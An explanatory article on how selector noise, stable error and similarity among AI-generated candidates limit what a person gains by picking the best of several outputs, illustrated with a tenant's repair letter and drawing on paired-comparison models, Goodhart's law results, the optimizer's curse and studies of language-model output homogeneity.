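# How Noise and Limited Comparison Restrict What People Achieve by Choosing Among AI Options

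## What it means for a person to select among AI proposals

In selection among AI proposals, an AI system produces several candidate outputs for one request and a person picks one. The candidates may be letters, images, plans or code. How much the person influences the result depends on how well they can tell the candidates apart, so the subject draws on statistics, consumer choice research and psychophysics, the measurement of how people perceive differences. The central question is whether a longer list of candidates gives the person more control.

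A tenant whose heating has failed wants a letter asking the landlord for a repair and a month of reduced rent. An AI assistant drafts sixteen versions of about 300 words each. Some are curt, some are friendly, and two cite housing law. The tenant reads them and sends one. Each version is a proposal, or option. The tenant makes the request and picks one proposal, while the assistant does all the writing. If a better letter was possible but the assistant did not draft it, the tenant cannot choose it.

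Some products already let users choose among AI proposals. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can request up to four attempts at the same task, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. After first trying the feature, the software developer Manton Reece (2025) remarked that nobody would ask a human assistant to code the same thing twice and keep the better version.

### Why the person's judgment is the scarce part

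Nobody asks a human assistant for sixteen versions of a letter, because the second costs as much as the first. With a language model, each extra version costs very little. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the strongest public models, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (the word fragments in which models write). Sixteen letters of 400 tokens each come to 6,400 tokens, or about 26 cents, not counting the prompt or any reasoning the model does before writing. The tenant then has 4,800 words to read, which takes twenty minutes at 240 words a minute. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $5, about twenty times the cost of the drafting. Comparing every pair of letters would take 120 comparisons, or 496 if there were thirty-two letters.

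Training a model is generally expensive and running it is cheap, so each further output costs little and sometimes almost nothing (*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, 2026). Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) start from the same point in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and argue that the human time available to check AI's work is now what limits how much an economy gets out of it. They point out that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short bursts of code, which a person can verify in seconds. Checking whether work is sound differs from picking the best of several sound pieces, but both tasks take up the same human time. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) study a situation closer to the tenant's, that of firms developing new products. They observe that generative AI sharply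 increases the number of ideas to be screened without increasing the screeners' capacity.

A person can also delegate the choice. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a user describes requesting four versions of a piece of code, pasting all four into a second model and asking it which one best fits the original request. This saves reading time, but it also removes the user's own judgment from the choice unless the user then checks the second model's answer.

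### Quality, error and gain

An option's true quality is how good it is by the standard the person would endorse with full information and time. For the tenant, full information would include what local law allows and how this landlord reacts to threats. The standard is the tenant's own, not a lawyer's, and it does not depend on luck, such as whether a letter arrives on a bad day. Suppose the sixteen letters have true qualities averaging 60 on a hundred-point scale, with a standard deviation of 10.

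One objection to the idea of a true quality is that people may not have fixed preferences. De Freitas and colleagues, writing about consumer research, hold that people construct their preferences when asked, under the influence of context and mood. On that view, there may be no fixed fact about which of two scented candles a buyer really prefers. The objection is stronger for choices purely of taste than for a letter with a practical purpose, since the tenant could learn things about the law and the landlord that would settle many of the comparisons.

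Perceived quality is the tenant's impression of a letter at the moment of choice. It equals true quality plus error, and the error has two parts. Selector noise changes from one judgment to the next. For example, the tenant might give the same letter 72 points in the evening and 58 the next morning. Stable error recurs whenever the same person judges the same letter. A tenant who mistakes legal-sounding phrases for strength will overrate the two letters that cite housing law at every reading, so rereading won't reveal the mistake. De Freitas and colleagues warn that evaluators can make this kind of error by mistaking the polish of AI-written ideas for merit. Such an error affects a choice only to the extent that it favors some options over others. If all sixteen letters are equally polished and the tenant overrates each by five points, the ranking stays the same.

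Selector accuracy, written ρ (rho), is the correlation between perceived and true quality across the options. It is 1 for a person who ranks the letters perfectly and 0 for one whose impressions are unrelated to quality. If the tenant's noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, equal to the spread of true quality, and there is no stable error, then ρ = 10/√(10² + 10²) = 0.71. Adding a stable error with the same standard deviation, unrelated to true quality, lowers ρ to 0.58. Rereading every letter many times and averaging the impressions would remove the noise and bring ρ back to 0.71, but no higher, because the stable error would remain.

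Selection gain is the expected true quality of the chosen option minus that of an option picked at random. A random pick from the sixteen letters scores 60 points on average. If the letters that the tenant picks in such cases average 72.5, the selection gain is 12.5 points. A gain of zero means that the tenant does no better on average than picking at random. The gain can be negative, as when a person reliably prefers florid letters that annoy landlords. Because the baseline is a random pick from the same list, selection gain does not measure the assistant's skill. If an upgrade improves every letter by 20 points, the tenant gets a better letter but the selection gain stays the same. For a given accuracy, the gain rises with the number of letters the tenant considers and with the spread in their quality.

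### Two models of a noisy choice

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published the first standard model of noisy choice in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same answer. His examples included lifted weights, shades of gray, handwriting specimens and English compositions. Thurstone supposed that each item produces an impression that varies around a typical value, following a normal distribution, and that the observer prefers whichever item makes the better impression at that moment.

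In the simplest version every option has the same amount of noise, with standard deviation σ, and the errors on two options are independent. The probability of choosing letter A over letter B is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where q is the quality of each letter and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The √2 is there because two errors enter each comparison. If A is worth 70 points, B is worth 60 and σ is 10, the fraction is 0.71 and the probability is 0.76. The tenant sends the worse of the two letters about one time in four.

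Strictly, q is the person's long-run average impression, which equals true quality only when there is no stable error. If the tenant consistently overrates letter B by ten points, the two letters seem equally good on average, and the tenant picks the better one half the time. If the tenant overrates B by twenty points, that rate falls to 24 percent.

Thurstone noted that errors on two options need not be independent, since a judge in a generous mood will think better of both. A shared error cancels in the comparison, so with a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the tenant's chance of picking the better letter rises from 76 to 84 percent. Options may also differ in how hard they are to judge. A companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927), works through a case in which judges vary one and a half times as much about one specimen as about another. For the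 letters, σ might be 10 for a plain letter and 15 for a better one that rests on a point of housing law. With a ten-point difference in quality, the tenant would then pick the better letter 71 percent of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)/\beta}}$$

Here β sets the amount of noise. The model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in 1929. A β of about 7.8 points matches the noise in the Thurstone example, and the tenant then picks the 70-point letter over the 60-point one with probability 0.78. When the noise is matched, the two models never differ by much more than two percentage points in their probabilities, so the choice between them is usually a matter of convenience.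 The logistic form is easy to work with as odds. In this example, a ten-point advantage means odds of 3.6 to 1, and each further ten points multiplies the odds by 3.6.

Researchers mostly use these models to estimate qualities from observed choices. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives an example with 303 students in Vienna who said, for each pair of six universities, where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Cattelan fitted the Thurstone model to all the pairs, counting each undecided answer as half a choice for either side, and obtained values of 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, on a scale that already includes the √2. The model's probability that a student prefers London is therefore Φ(0.982 − 0.561) = 0.66, which agrees with the raw count. These estimates measure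 only differences in quality between the options. Two students can make identical choices even if one likes all six universities and the other likes none. Similarly, a tenant's pick does not reveal whether any of the letters was good enough to send.

The tenant now chooses among sixteen letters rather than two. In the general model that Vojnović and Yun (2017) describe in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, each option's perceived value is its strength plus a random error, and the person takes the option with the largest perceived value. If the errors follow a double exponential distribution, the model becomes a simple extension of Bradley-Terry in which an option's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(q/β), where q is its strength. Suppose one letter is worth 70 points and the other fifteen are worth 60 each. With β still at 7.8, the tenant picks the best letter 19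 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent when choosing at random. In a real batch the other letters would differ in value, and a tenant who missed the best one would often pick another good one, so selection gain is a better measure of success than the chance of finding the best.

### Whether a longer list gives more control

Control is roughly the extent to which the letter sent reflects what the tenant wants rather than luck or how the assistant composed the list. Sonsino and Mandelbaum (2001), in *On Preference for Flexibility and Complexity Aversion*, state two opposing expectations about menus of any kind. A menu should be worth more to people as it grows if they want flexibility, but it may be worth less if they dislike complexity.

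The case for longer lists is that the tenant can ignore whatever is of no use. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, by the economist David Kreps (1979), formalizes this idea as the condition that a set of options is at least as good as every one of its subsets. The paper also allows two sets combined to be strictly better than either alone. A tenant who does not yet know whether the landlord will be apologetic or hostile has reason to want both friendly and stern letters, and to decide later. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Harmful Options* gives the intuition that a rational agent who has X, and is offered a Y they know to be worse, can keep choosing X. On this view, a tenant who would have been content with four letters can read four and stop, so the other twelve do no harm and may even contain an argument the tenant had not thought of.

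According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejected the assumption that more choice is always better. One argument against that assumption questions Yudkowsky's condition that the person knows Y to be worse. A reader of the essay replied that a blind choice between a lady and a tiger is preferable to a blind choice between a lady and two tigers. The bad letters among the twelve extra ones are not labeled, so the tenant has to read a letter to reject it. Twenty minutes allow five minutes each for four letters but only seventy-five seconds each for sixteen. If hurried reading is noisier, more of the result is left to chance. *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice* (2009), by Dmitri Kuksov and Miguel Villas-Boas, presents a theory of shopping based on the effort of evaluating options. A buyer who faces too many alternatives may give up because evaluating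 them takes too much effort, and a buyer who faces too few may not bother to look, so a choice is most likely with some number in between.

Hurried people may also rely on cues that someone else controls. De Freitas and colleagues argue that evaluators under load turn to fluency, source and surface coherence, which are all features of how an idea is presented. The makeup of the list can steer people too. *Why We Like Middle Options, Small Menus*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an economic argument that buyers who are unsure of their own needs treat the range on offer as information, so a firm may try to manipulate their beliefs through the varieties it sells. A tenant who wants a moderate letter but sees three very harsh ones in the batch may mistake a fairly harsh one for the middle course. *Do We Have Too Much Choice* describes a milder position, the Sufficiency View, which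 holds that beyond some level further choice improves neither wellbeing nor autonomy, whether or not it does harm.

Defenders of long lists can answer that the tenant may decide in advance to read only four letters. But if those are the four at the top of the screen, whoever ordered the list has made most of the selection, and the tenant has no more control than a list of four would have given. A longer list raises the quality of the best letter available, and the tenant benefits as long as selector accuracy holds up as the list grows. The two sides make different assumptions about how far the reader's accuracy falls and whether it falls fast enough to cancel the benefit, and each is right under its own assumption.

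## Calculating the expected gain from the best of k noisily judged options

When true quality and error both follow normal distributions, the selection gain is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{gain} = s_q \times \rho \times m(k)$$

Here s_q is the spread (standard deviation) of true quality across the options, ρ is selector accuracy, and m(k) is the average of the largest of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the tenant with sixteen letters, s_q is 10 points, ρ is 0.71 and m(16) is 1.77, so the gain is 12.5 points.

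Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how fast a herd will improve. In *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle*, the yearly improvement in a trait depends on selection intensity, how accurately breeders know each animal's genetic merit, the spread of that merit, and the time between generations. Selection intensity corresponds to m(k), except that breeders usually keep several animals. *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions and Response to Selection for Milk Production Traits* applies the formula to dairy sheep, where breeders would keep ten or fifteen rams from 30 candidates in Greece and 600 in France. Keeping the best ten of thirty gives an average intensity of 1.06, compared with 2.04 for keeping only the best one.

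### Deriving the formula

If true quality and error are independent, their variances add, so the spread of perceived quality is

$$s_p = \sqrt{s_q^2 + s_e^2}$$

where s_e is the spread of the error. Selector noise and stable error both count toward s_e, because either can put the wrong letter on top in a single reading. Selector accuracy is then

$$\rho = \frac{s_q}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + s_e^2}}$$

With 10 points of true spread and 10 points of noise, perceived quality has a spread of 14.1 points.

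The tenant picks the letter that seems best. On average, the highest of k impressions is m(k) standard deviations above the mean. For sixteen letters, the average highest impression is 60 + 14.1 × 1.77, or 85 points. The chosen letter is usually worth less than it seems.

Consider a letter that seems to be worth 80 points. It may be a 70-point letter that the tenant overrated by ten points, or a 90-point letter that the tenant underrated by ten. Errors of +10 and −10 are equally likely, but the assistant writes about 55 times as many letters near 70 as near 90, so the first explanation is about 55 times as likely. True quality therefore tends to lie closer to the average than perceived quality does, an effect known as regression toward the mean. For normal distributions the relation is a straight line:

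$$E[q \mid p] = \mu + \rho^2 (p - \mu)$$

Here p is the perceived quality of a letter, q its true quality and μ the average quality of all letters. Since ρ² is 0.5 in this example, half of any apparent advantage is real on average, so a letter that seems 25 points better than μ is expected to be 12.5 points better. This is the tenant's expected gain. In symbols, the gain is ρ² × s_p × m(k), which simplifies to the formula above because ρ × s_p equals s_q.

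*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on search algorithms, states the general result, which it credits to the statisticians David and Galambos, and gives the variance around the average. The tenant choosing among sixteen letters gets one worth 72.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. The chosen letter is worse than the assistant's average letter one time in seventeen. Whenever the noise equals the spread in quality, the chance of choosing a below-average option is exactly 1/(k + 1).

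### How much noise costs at each list length

No exact general formula exists for m(k), but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives computed values for lists of up to 200 options. The table shows m(k) and the gains when true quality has a spread of 10 points. The last column adds a stable error of 10 points to the 10 points of noise.

| Options (k) | m(k) | Gain with no error (ρ = 1) | Gain with noise (ρ = 0.71) | Gain with noise and stable error (ρ = 0.58) |
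|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 13.5 |

A perfect chooser gains 10.3 points from four letters. A tenant with ρ = 0.71 gains slightly less than that from eight letters and slightly more from nine, so this tenant needs five extra letters to make up for the noise. The number of extra letters then rises steeply. The tenant needs 28 letters to match a perfect chooser who has eight, and 98 to match one who has sixteen. At 75 seconds a letter, reading 98 letters takes about two hours.

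The tenant can also try to judge more accurately. Cutting the noise from 10 points to 5 raises ρ to 0.89 and the gain from sixteen letters to 15.8 points. With the noise still at 10 points, the tenant would need 49 letters to gain as much, because each doubling of the list adds less than the one before. Going from four letters to eight adds 2.8 points, while going from 32 to 64 adds 1.9. Whether halving the noise takes less work than reading another 33 letters depends on how the tenant does it.

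The formula also assumes that the letters vary independently. If the assistant produces sixteen near-copies of one good letter, their average quality is high but s_q is small, and the tenant gains little by choosing among them.

### The difference between a discount and a ceiling

If noise is normally distributed and stays the same size however long the list is, ρ does not depend on k. The tenant with ρ = 0.71 loses 29 percent of a perfect chooser's gain whether there are two letters or sixty-four. Noise of this kind reduces the gain but sets no upper limit on it, because m(k) keeps growing with k.

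The expected gain grows very slowly as options are added. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln k) as an upper bound on m(k), so squaring the number of options raises the bound by only 41 percent. A tenant with ρ = 0.1 would need tens of millions of letters to gain what a perfect chooser gains from two. The lack of a ceiling therefore helps a very inaccurate chooser little, but a moderately accurate one still gains from a longer list at any length they could realistically read.

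The true quality of real letters has a maximum, so even a perfect chooser's gain levels off as the list grows. With normal noise, a noisy chooser's gain slowly approaches the same limit. It levels off lower only if at least one of the assumptions fails. For example, the tenant might hurry through a longer list and judge each letter less accurately, or might stop reading early. A tenant who reads only eight of sixty-four letters gains 10.1 points instead of 16.6.

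The distribution of the errors may also limit the gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a simple case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In their example, true quality is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which each extra point of error is less likely than the last by a constant factor. Once a score exceeds the highest possible quality, a still higher score indicates only a larger error, and the expected quality stops rising.

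For letters with quality spread evenly from about 43 to 77 points and an error spread of 10, their formula limits the gain to 8.4 points however long the list is. A perfect chooser's gain would approach 17.3. Quality and error have the same spreads as in the tenant's original case, and ρ is again 0.71, so selector accuracy alone does not determine whether the gain has a ceiling.

### Errors with heavy tails

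A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how heavy-tailed errors affect selection. In its model, an option's score is its true value plus an independent error. The paper calculates the average true value of options that score above a cutoff as the cutoff rises without limit. This is similar to picking the best of more and more options, since the winning score keeps rising.

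If the errors have light enough tails, as normal errors do, and true value has no upper bound, the average true value of the chosen option also rises without limit as k grows. If the errors have a heavy tail, and the tail of true value is lighter by a large enough margin, the average falls back to that of a random option. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because selection then achieves nothing. The gain cannot be negative, though, as long as errors are independent of quality, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one.

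The two outcomes differ because very high scores tend to arise in different ways. With normal distributions, a very high score usually combines a moderately large error with a moderately good option, since an enormous value of either one is much less likely. With heavy-tailed errors, it most likely comes from one enormous error. Such an error is almost as likely to fall on an ordinary option as on a good one, so the score is very weak evidence of quality.

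A rougher example shows the effect on lists of ordinary length. Suppose the tenant has the usual 10 points of noise but also misreads one letter in a hundred so badly that it beats every letter read properly. This rarely matters with four letters, but with sixty-four there is a 47 percent chance of at least one such misreading, and the letter that wins because of it is usually of average quality. The gain peaks at about 11 points with about two dozen letters and falls to about 9 with sixty-four. It would rise again with thousands of letters, because the tenant would be choosing among many misread ones. If the errors really had a heavy tail, however, larger errors would keep appearing as the list grew.

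El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, and ρ is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 percent of options can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a ρ of 0.99995. By the same rule, picking one letter out of sixteen would require about 0.998. Their criterion, that scores still track quality among the top options, is stricter than requiring a positive gain from selection. Still, scores that seem very accurate across the whole list may be a poor guide to its best few options.

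Evidence on the tails of real errors is limited. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model, a program trained to predict how people would rate an AI's output, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, which they take as a sign that the errors have light tails too. A person's errors may be distributed differently. Someone rating letters on a hundred-point scale cannot make an unlimited error, so the limiting result does not apply literally, but occasional gross misreadings are enough to cause the peak in the example above.

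### When error depends on quality

A person's errors may also be related to quality. Suppose the best letters rest on points of law that the tenant does not follow. The tenant will tend to underrate good letters, which makes the correlation between quality and error negative. A tenant who exaggerates the differences between letters has a positive correlation. If c is this correlation and everything is still normal, the gain formula still holds but accuracy becomes

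$$\rho = \frac{s_q + c\,s_e}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + s_e^2 + 2c\,s_q s_e}}$$

When the quality and error spreads are both 10 points, a c of 0.5 raises ρ to 0.87 and the gain from sixteen letters to 15.3 points, while a c of −0.5 lowers them to 0.5 and 8.8 points. If the error spread is 20 points and c is −0.6, ρ is negative. The tenant would then do better to pick at random, because choosing among sixteen letters loses 2.2 points on average and choosing among sixty-four loses 2.9.

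Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the same dependence as the required score rises. They find that in the normal case true quality still rises without limit, provided it varies more than the error does. They also find that a negative correlation raises the expected quality of an option with a given high score. This is consistent with the figures above because a negative correlation also makes high scores rarer, so the best of sixteen options reaches a lower score.

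The result is much worse in the second case, where quality follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, and errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest for the lowest-quality options. Selecting for high scores then means selecting for large errors, which occur mostly on bad options, so the expected quality of the selected option falls toward the minimum.

Even normally distributed errors can remove the gain if their size depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the chooser judges very good and very bad options perfectly but makes large, unbiased errors on middling ones. The tenant, for instance, could judge letters below 50 or above 70 points without error but have noise of 20 points on all the others. The letter that seems best of sixteen would then usually be a middling one that the tenant had overrated. The gain goes to zero as the required score rises.

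*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) shows that reducing noise does not hurt a chooser who selects a fixed share of the options, provided all errors shrink in proportion. The share of selected options above any quality standard never falls, however the errors are related to quality. Lagziel and Lehrer had earlier shown that average quality does not rise with noise when errors are independent of quality. The newer, stronger result also applies to picking the best of k, which is mathematically a weighted average of selections at different fixed shares. A tenant who shrinks all errors in proportion therefore never does worse on average, even if those errors favor bad letters. The guarantee does not cover removing one source of error while leaving another in place, because that changes the shape of the total error.

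Lu and Smits find that more noise can instead raise the average quality of the accepted options when a chooser accepts everything that seems to meet a fixed standard. With normal, independent errors, this happens only if a noise-free chooser would accept more than about 80 percent of the options. Suppose the tenant shortlists every letter that seems worth at least 50 points. Without noise, 84 percent of letters pass, and they average 62.9 points. Noise of about 6.5 points reduces the share to 80 percent and raises the average by less than a tenth of a point.

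The noisier shortlist is still worse on what Lu and Smits call selection loss, which weights each wrong acceptance or rejection by how far the option is from the standard. Selection loss never falls as noise grows. When error is positively correlated with quality, noise can raise the shortlist's average quality even if the acceptance rate is only just over half. When the correlation is negative, a little noise raises the average if a noise-free chooser would accept fewer than half of the options. Average quality is therefore a poor way to compare two people's accuracy unless both shortlist the same share of options.

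### The optimizer's curse

The tenant who thinks the winning letter is worth 85 points gets one worth 72.5 on average. This happens even if the tenant's impressions of individual letters are neither too high nor too low on average. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this disappointment the optimizer's curse. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives everyday examples, such as products ordered online that turn out worse than expected.

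*Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three alternatives are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with an error that has mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is m(3), so the analyst expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. With thirty worthless alternatives, the highest estimate would average about 2. Because the options do not differ in value, ρ is zero and the whole apparent gain is error.

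When the options do differ, the disappointment is smaller. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original paper's figures for such cases, which were wrong because of a simulation error. If the three true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the analyst picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen one by an average of 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper reported 0.22). For example, if the letters are worth 50, 60 and 70 points and the noise is 10 points, the tenant usually picks the best letter but overestimates the chosen letter by 5.4 points on average. If the true values are two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best alternative 92 percent of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.21.

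Under the assumptions of the gain formula, disappointment grows in proportion to the gain as the list gets longer. The tenant who chooses from sixty-four letters expects 93 points and gets 76.6. This letter is better than the one from the shorter list but falls further short of expectations, so disappointment does not mean the longer list was a mistake.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, described in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to adjust the estimates before comparing them. The chooser starts with a prior, a distribution of how good such options generally are, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each estimate. For normal distributions, this is the straight-line formula from the derivation. Each estimate shrinks toward the average, so a letter estimated at 85 points gets an adjusted value of 72.5. If the prior and the noise level are right, the adjusted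 value of the chosen letter is correct on average, so the chooser should no longer expect to be disappointed.

When every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinking preserves the ranking, so the tenant sends the same letter with more realistic expectations. The choice can change when some options are harder to judge than others. Suppose a plain letter seems worth 80 points, with noise of 10, and a letter that rests on housing law seems worth 82, with noise of 15. The adjusted values are 70 and 66.8, so the tenant should send the plain letter.

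A reader of Muehlhauser's essay gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled correctly. The other nine held 45 coins each, but random errors made their labels range from 36 to 60. A person who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, five fewer than the correctly labeled box held.

Another reader objected that it is unclear which prior to use. One answer is to estimate it from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from 2007 both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of a group and estimates the group's average and spread as well as each option's value. Geneticists also risk overestimating the top candidates when they scan the genome for variants linked to a disease. *SumVg*, a paper on estimating heritability,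 explains that the strongest apparent effects are partly due to chance, so the true effects of those variants tend to be smaller.

One of the corrections covered in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* uses a result called Tweedie's formula, which needs no explicit prior. In the tenant's terms it is

$$E[q \mid p] = p + s_e^2 \, \frac{d}{dp} \log f(p)$$

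where f is the distribution of perceived quality across all the letters. The derivative is negative wherever high scores are getting rarer, so the correction pulls high scores down. At 85 points it is −0.125, and multiplying by the noise variance of 100 gives a correction of −12.5, the same as before. The method requires enough scores to estimate the shape of f, which a genome scan provides and sixteen letters do not. It also requires the size of the noise, which a single reading of each letter cannot reveal.

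Companies also use shrinkage. Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a version at Meta and report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its modeling assumptions were substantially wrong.

How much to shrink depends heavily on how much the options really differ. If the true spread is 10 points and the noise is also 10, the tenant should believe half of a letter's apparent advantage. If the true spread is only 3 points and the noise is still 10, the tenant should believe 8 percent of it, so a letter that seems 25 points better than average is probably about two points better.

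## Checking whether the options differ enough to be told apart

Before reading all sixteen letters, the tenant can make a few trial comparisons to check whether the letters differ enough to be worth choosing among. Psychophysics has a unit for measuring how much they differ.

### The just-noticeable difference

A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the difference in quality at which a person picks the better of two options a set share of the time, usually 75 percent, which is halfway between guessing and certainty. In the simplest Thurstone model, the JND is 0.95 times the standard deviation of the noise, so halving the noise also halves the JND. With 10 points of noise, the tenant's JND is 9.5 points.

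The just-noticeable difference (JND) comes from experiments on physical quantities such as weight. Suppose an observer repeatedly lifts a 100-gram weight and a slightly heavier one and says which is heavier. The observer is right 63 percent of the time when the second weighs 101 grams, 75 percent at 102 grams and 91 percent at 104 grams. A graph of these percentages against the difference in weight is called a psychometric curve. It starts at 50 percent, where the weights are equal, and levels off near 100 percent. The JND is the difference at which the curve crosses 75 percent, which is 2 grams here.

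In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the JND grows in proportion to the quantity being judged. By Weber's law, an observer who needs an extra 2 grams to notice a difference at 100 grams needs an extra 20 grams at a kilogram. The law holds roughly for many senses, though it fails for very faint stimuli. It may well apply to the length of the letters, since thirty extra words stand out more in a short letter than in a long one. It doesn't carry over directly to quality, because a hundred-point scale has no natural zero. The simplest Thurstone model assumes the same JND everywhere on the scale.

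Nobody knows the true quality of the letters in advance, so an experimenter has to use the curve in reverse and infer the difference from the choices. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, give the conversion:

$$d = 1.48 \times \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here p is the share of judgments that favor one option, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and d is the distance between the options, where one unit is the difference at which 75 percent of judgments favor the same option. In one example, 23 of 30 judgments favor one image over another, so the two are 1.08 units apart. A share of 91 percent means they are two units apart. If all 30 judgments agree, the formula gives an infinite distance, so the method needs pairs close enough that people sometimes choose differently.

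Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call this unit a just-objectionable difference, because people can see a difference between two options without preferring either. In their example, a blurred photograph and a grainy one look different, but people may find them equally far from a clean original. The tenant can likewise tell a friendly letter from a stern one and still think them equally good. Most researchers use "JND" for units of both visible difference and quality difference, but selection gain depends on differences in quality, such as the tenant's 9.5 points.

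### Why similarity hurts twice

When the letters become more alike, the best one is less far above the average, so there is less to gain. The noise also becomes larger relative to the remaining differences, so the tenant finds the best letter less often. With no stable error, both effects appear in the gain formula once ρ is written out:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s_q^2}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + \sigma^2}} \times m(k)$$

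When the noise σ and the quality spread are both 1, choosing from two options gives a gain of 0.40 and choosing from sixteen gives 1.25. Halving the spread to 0.5 would halve a perfect chooser's gain, but with this noise it cuts the gain by a factor of 3.2. Choosing from sixteen options then gives 0.40, about as much as choosing from two did before.

If the spread among the tenant's letters falls from 10 points to 5, ρ falls from 0.71 to 0.45 and the gain from choosing among sixteen letters falls from 12.5 points to 4. The tenant would need tens of millions of letters to bring the gain back to 12.5 points. Each further halving of the spread cuts the gain by a larger factor, which approaches four once the spread is small compared with the noise.

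### How alike the outputs of language models are

The best-known study of this question is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, a dataset they named Infinity-Chat, and tested 25 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. The researchers then turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

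A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of the combinations of model and request. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar average for repeated answers from one model, about 0.80 over 100 prompts with 50 responses each.

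These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated this from the original study's data. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same request that express different ideas score 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these different-idea pairs exceed 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for this baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Rewording the request raised measured diversity.

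Neither study had a human comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) included one, using 390 prompts in 13 languages and 23 models that each answered every prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and nobody answered the same prompt fifty times, so comparing 0.857 with 0.657 sets one model against several people. It is fairer to compare different models with different people, and the models' answers were still more alike in every language except Basque. A tenant who requests sixteen letters from one assistant can therefore expect less variety than sixteen people would provide.

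Whether AI responses are becoming more alike depends on whether one compares responses from the same model or from different models. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 279 prompts, using 25 measures of wording, structure, style and meaning. In five model families followed from 2024 to 2026, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

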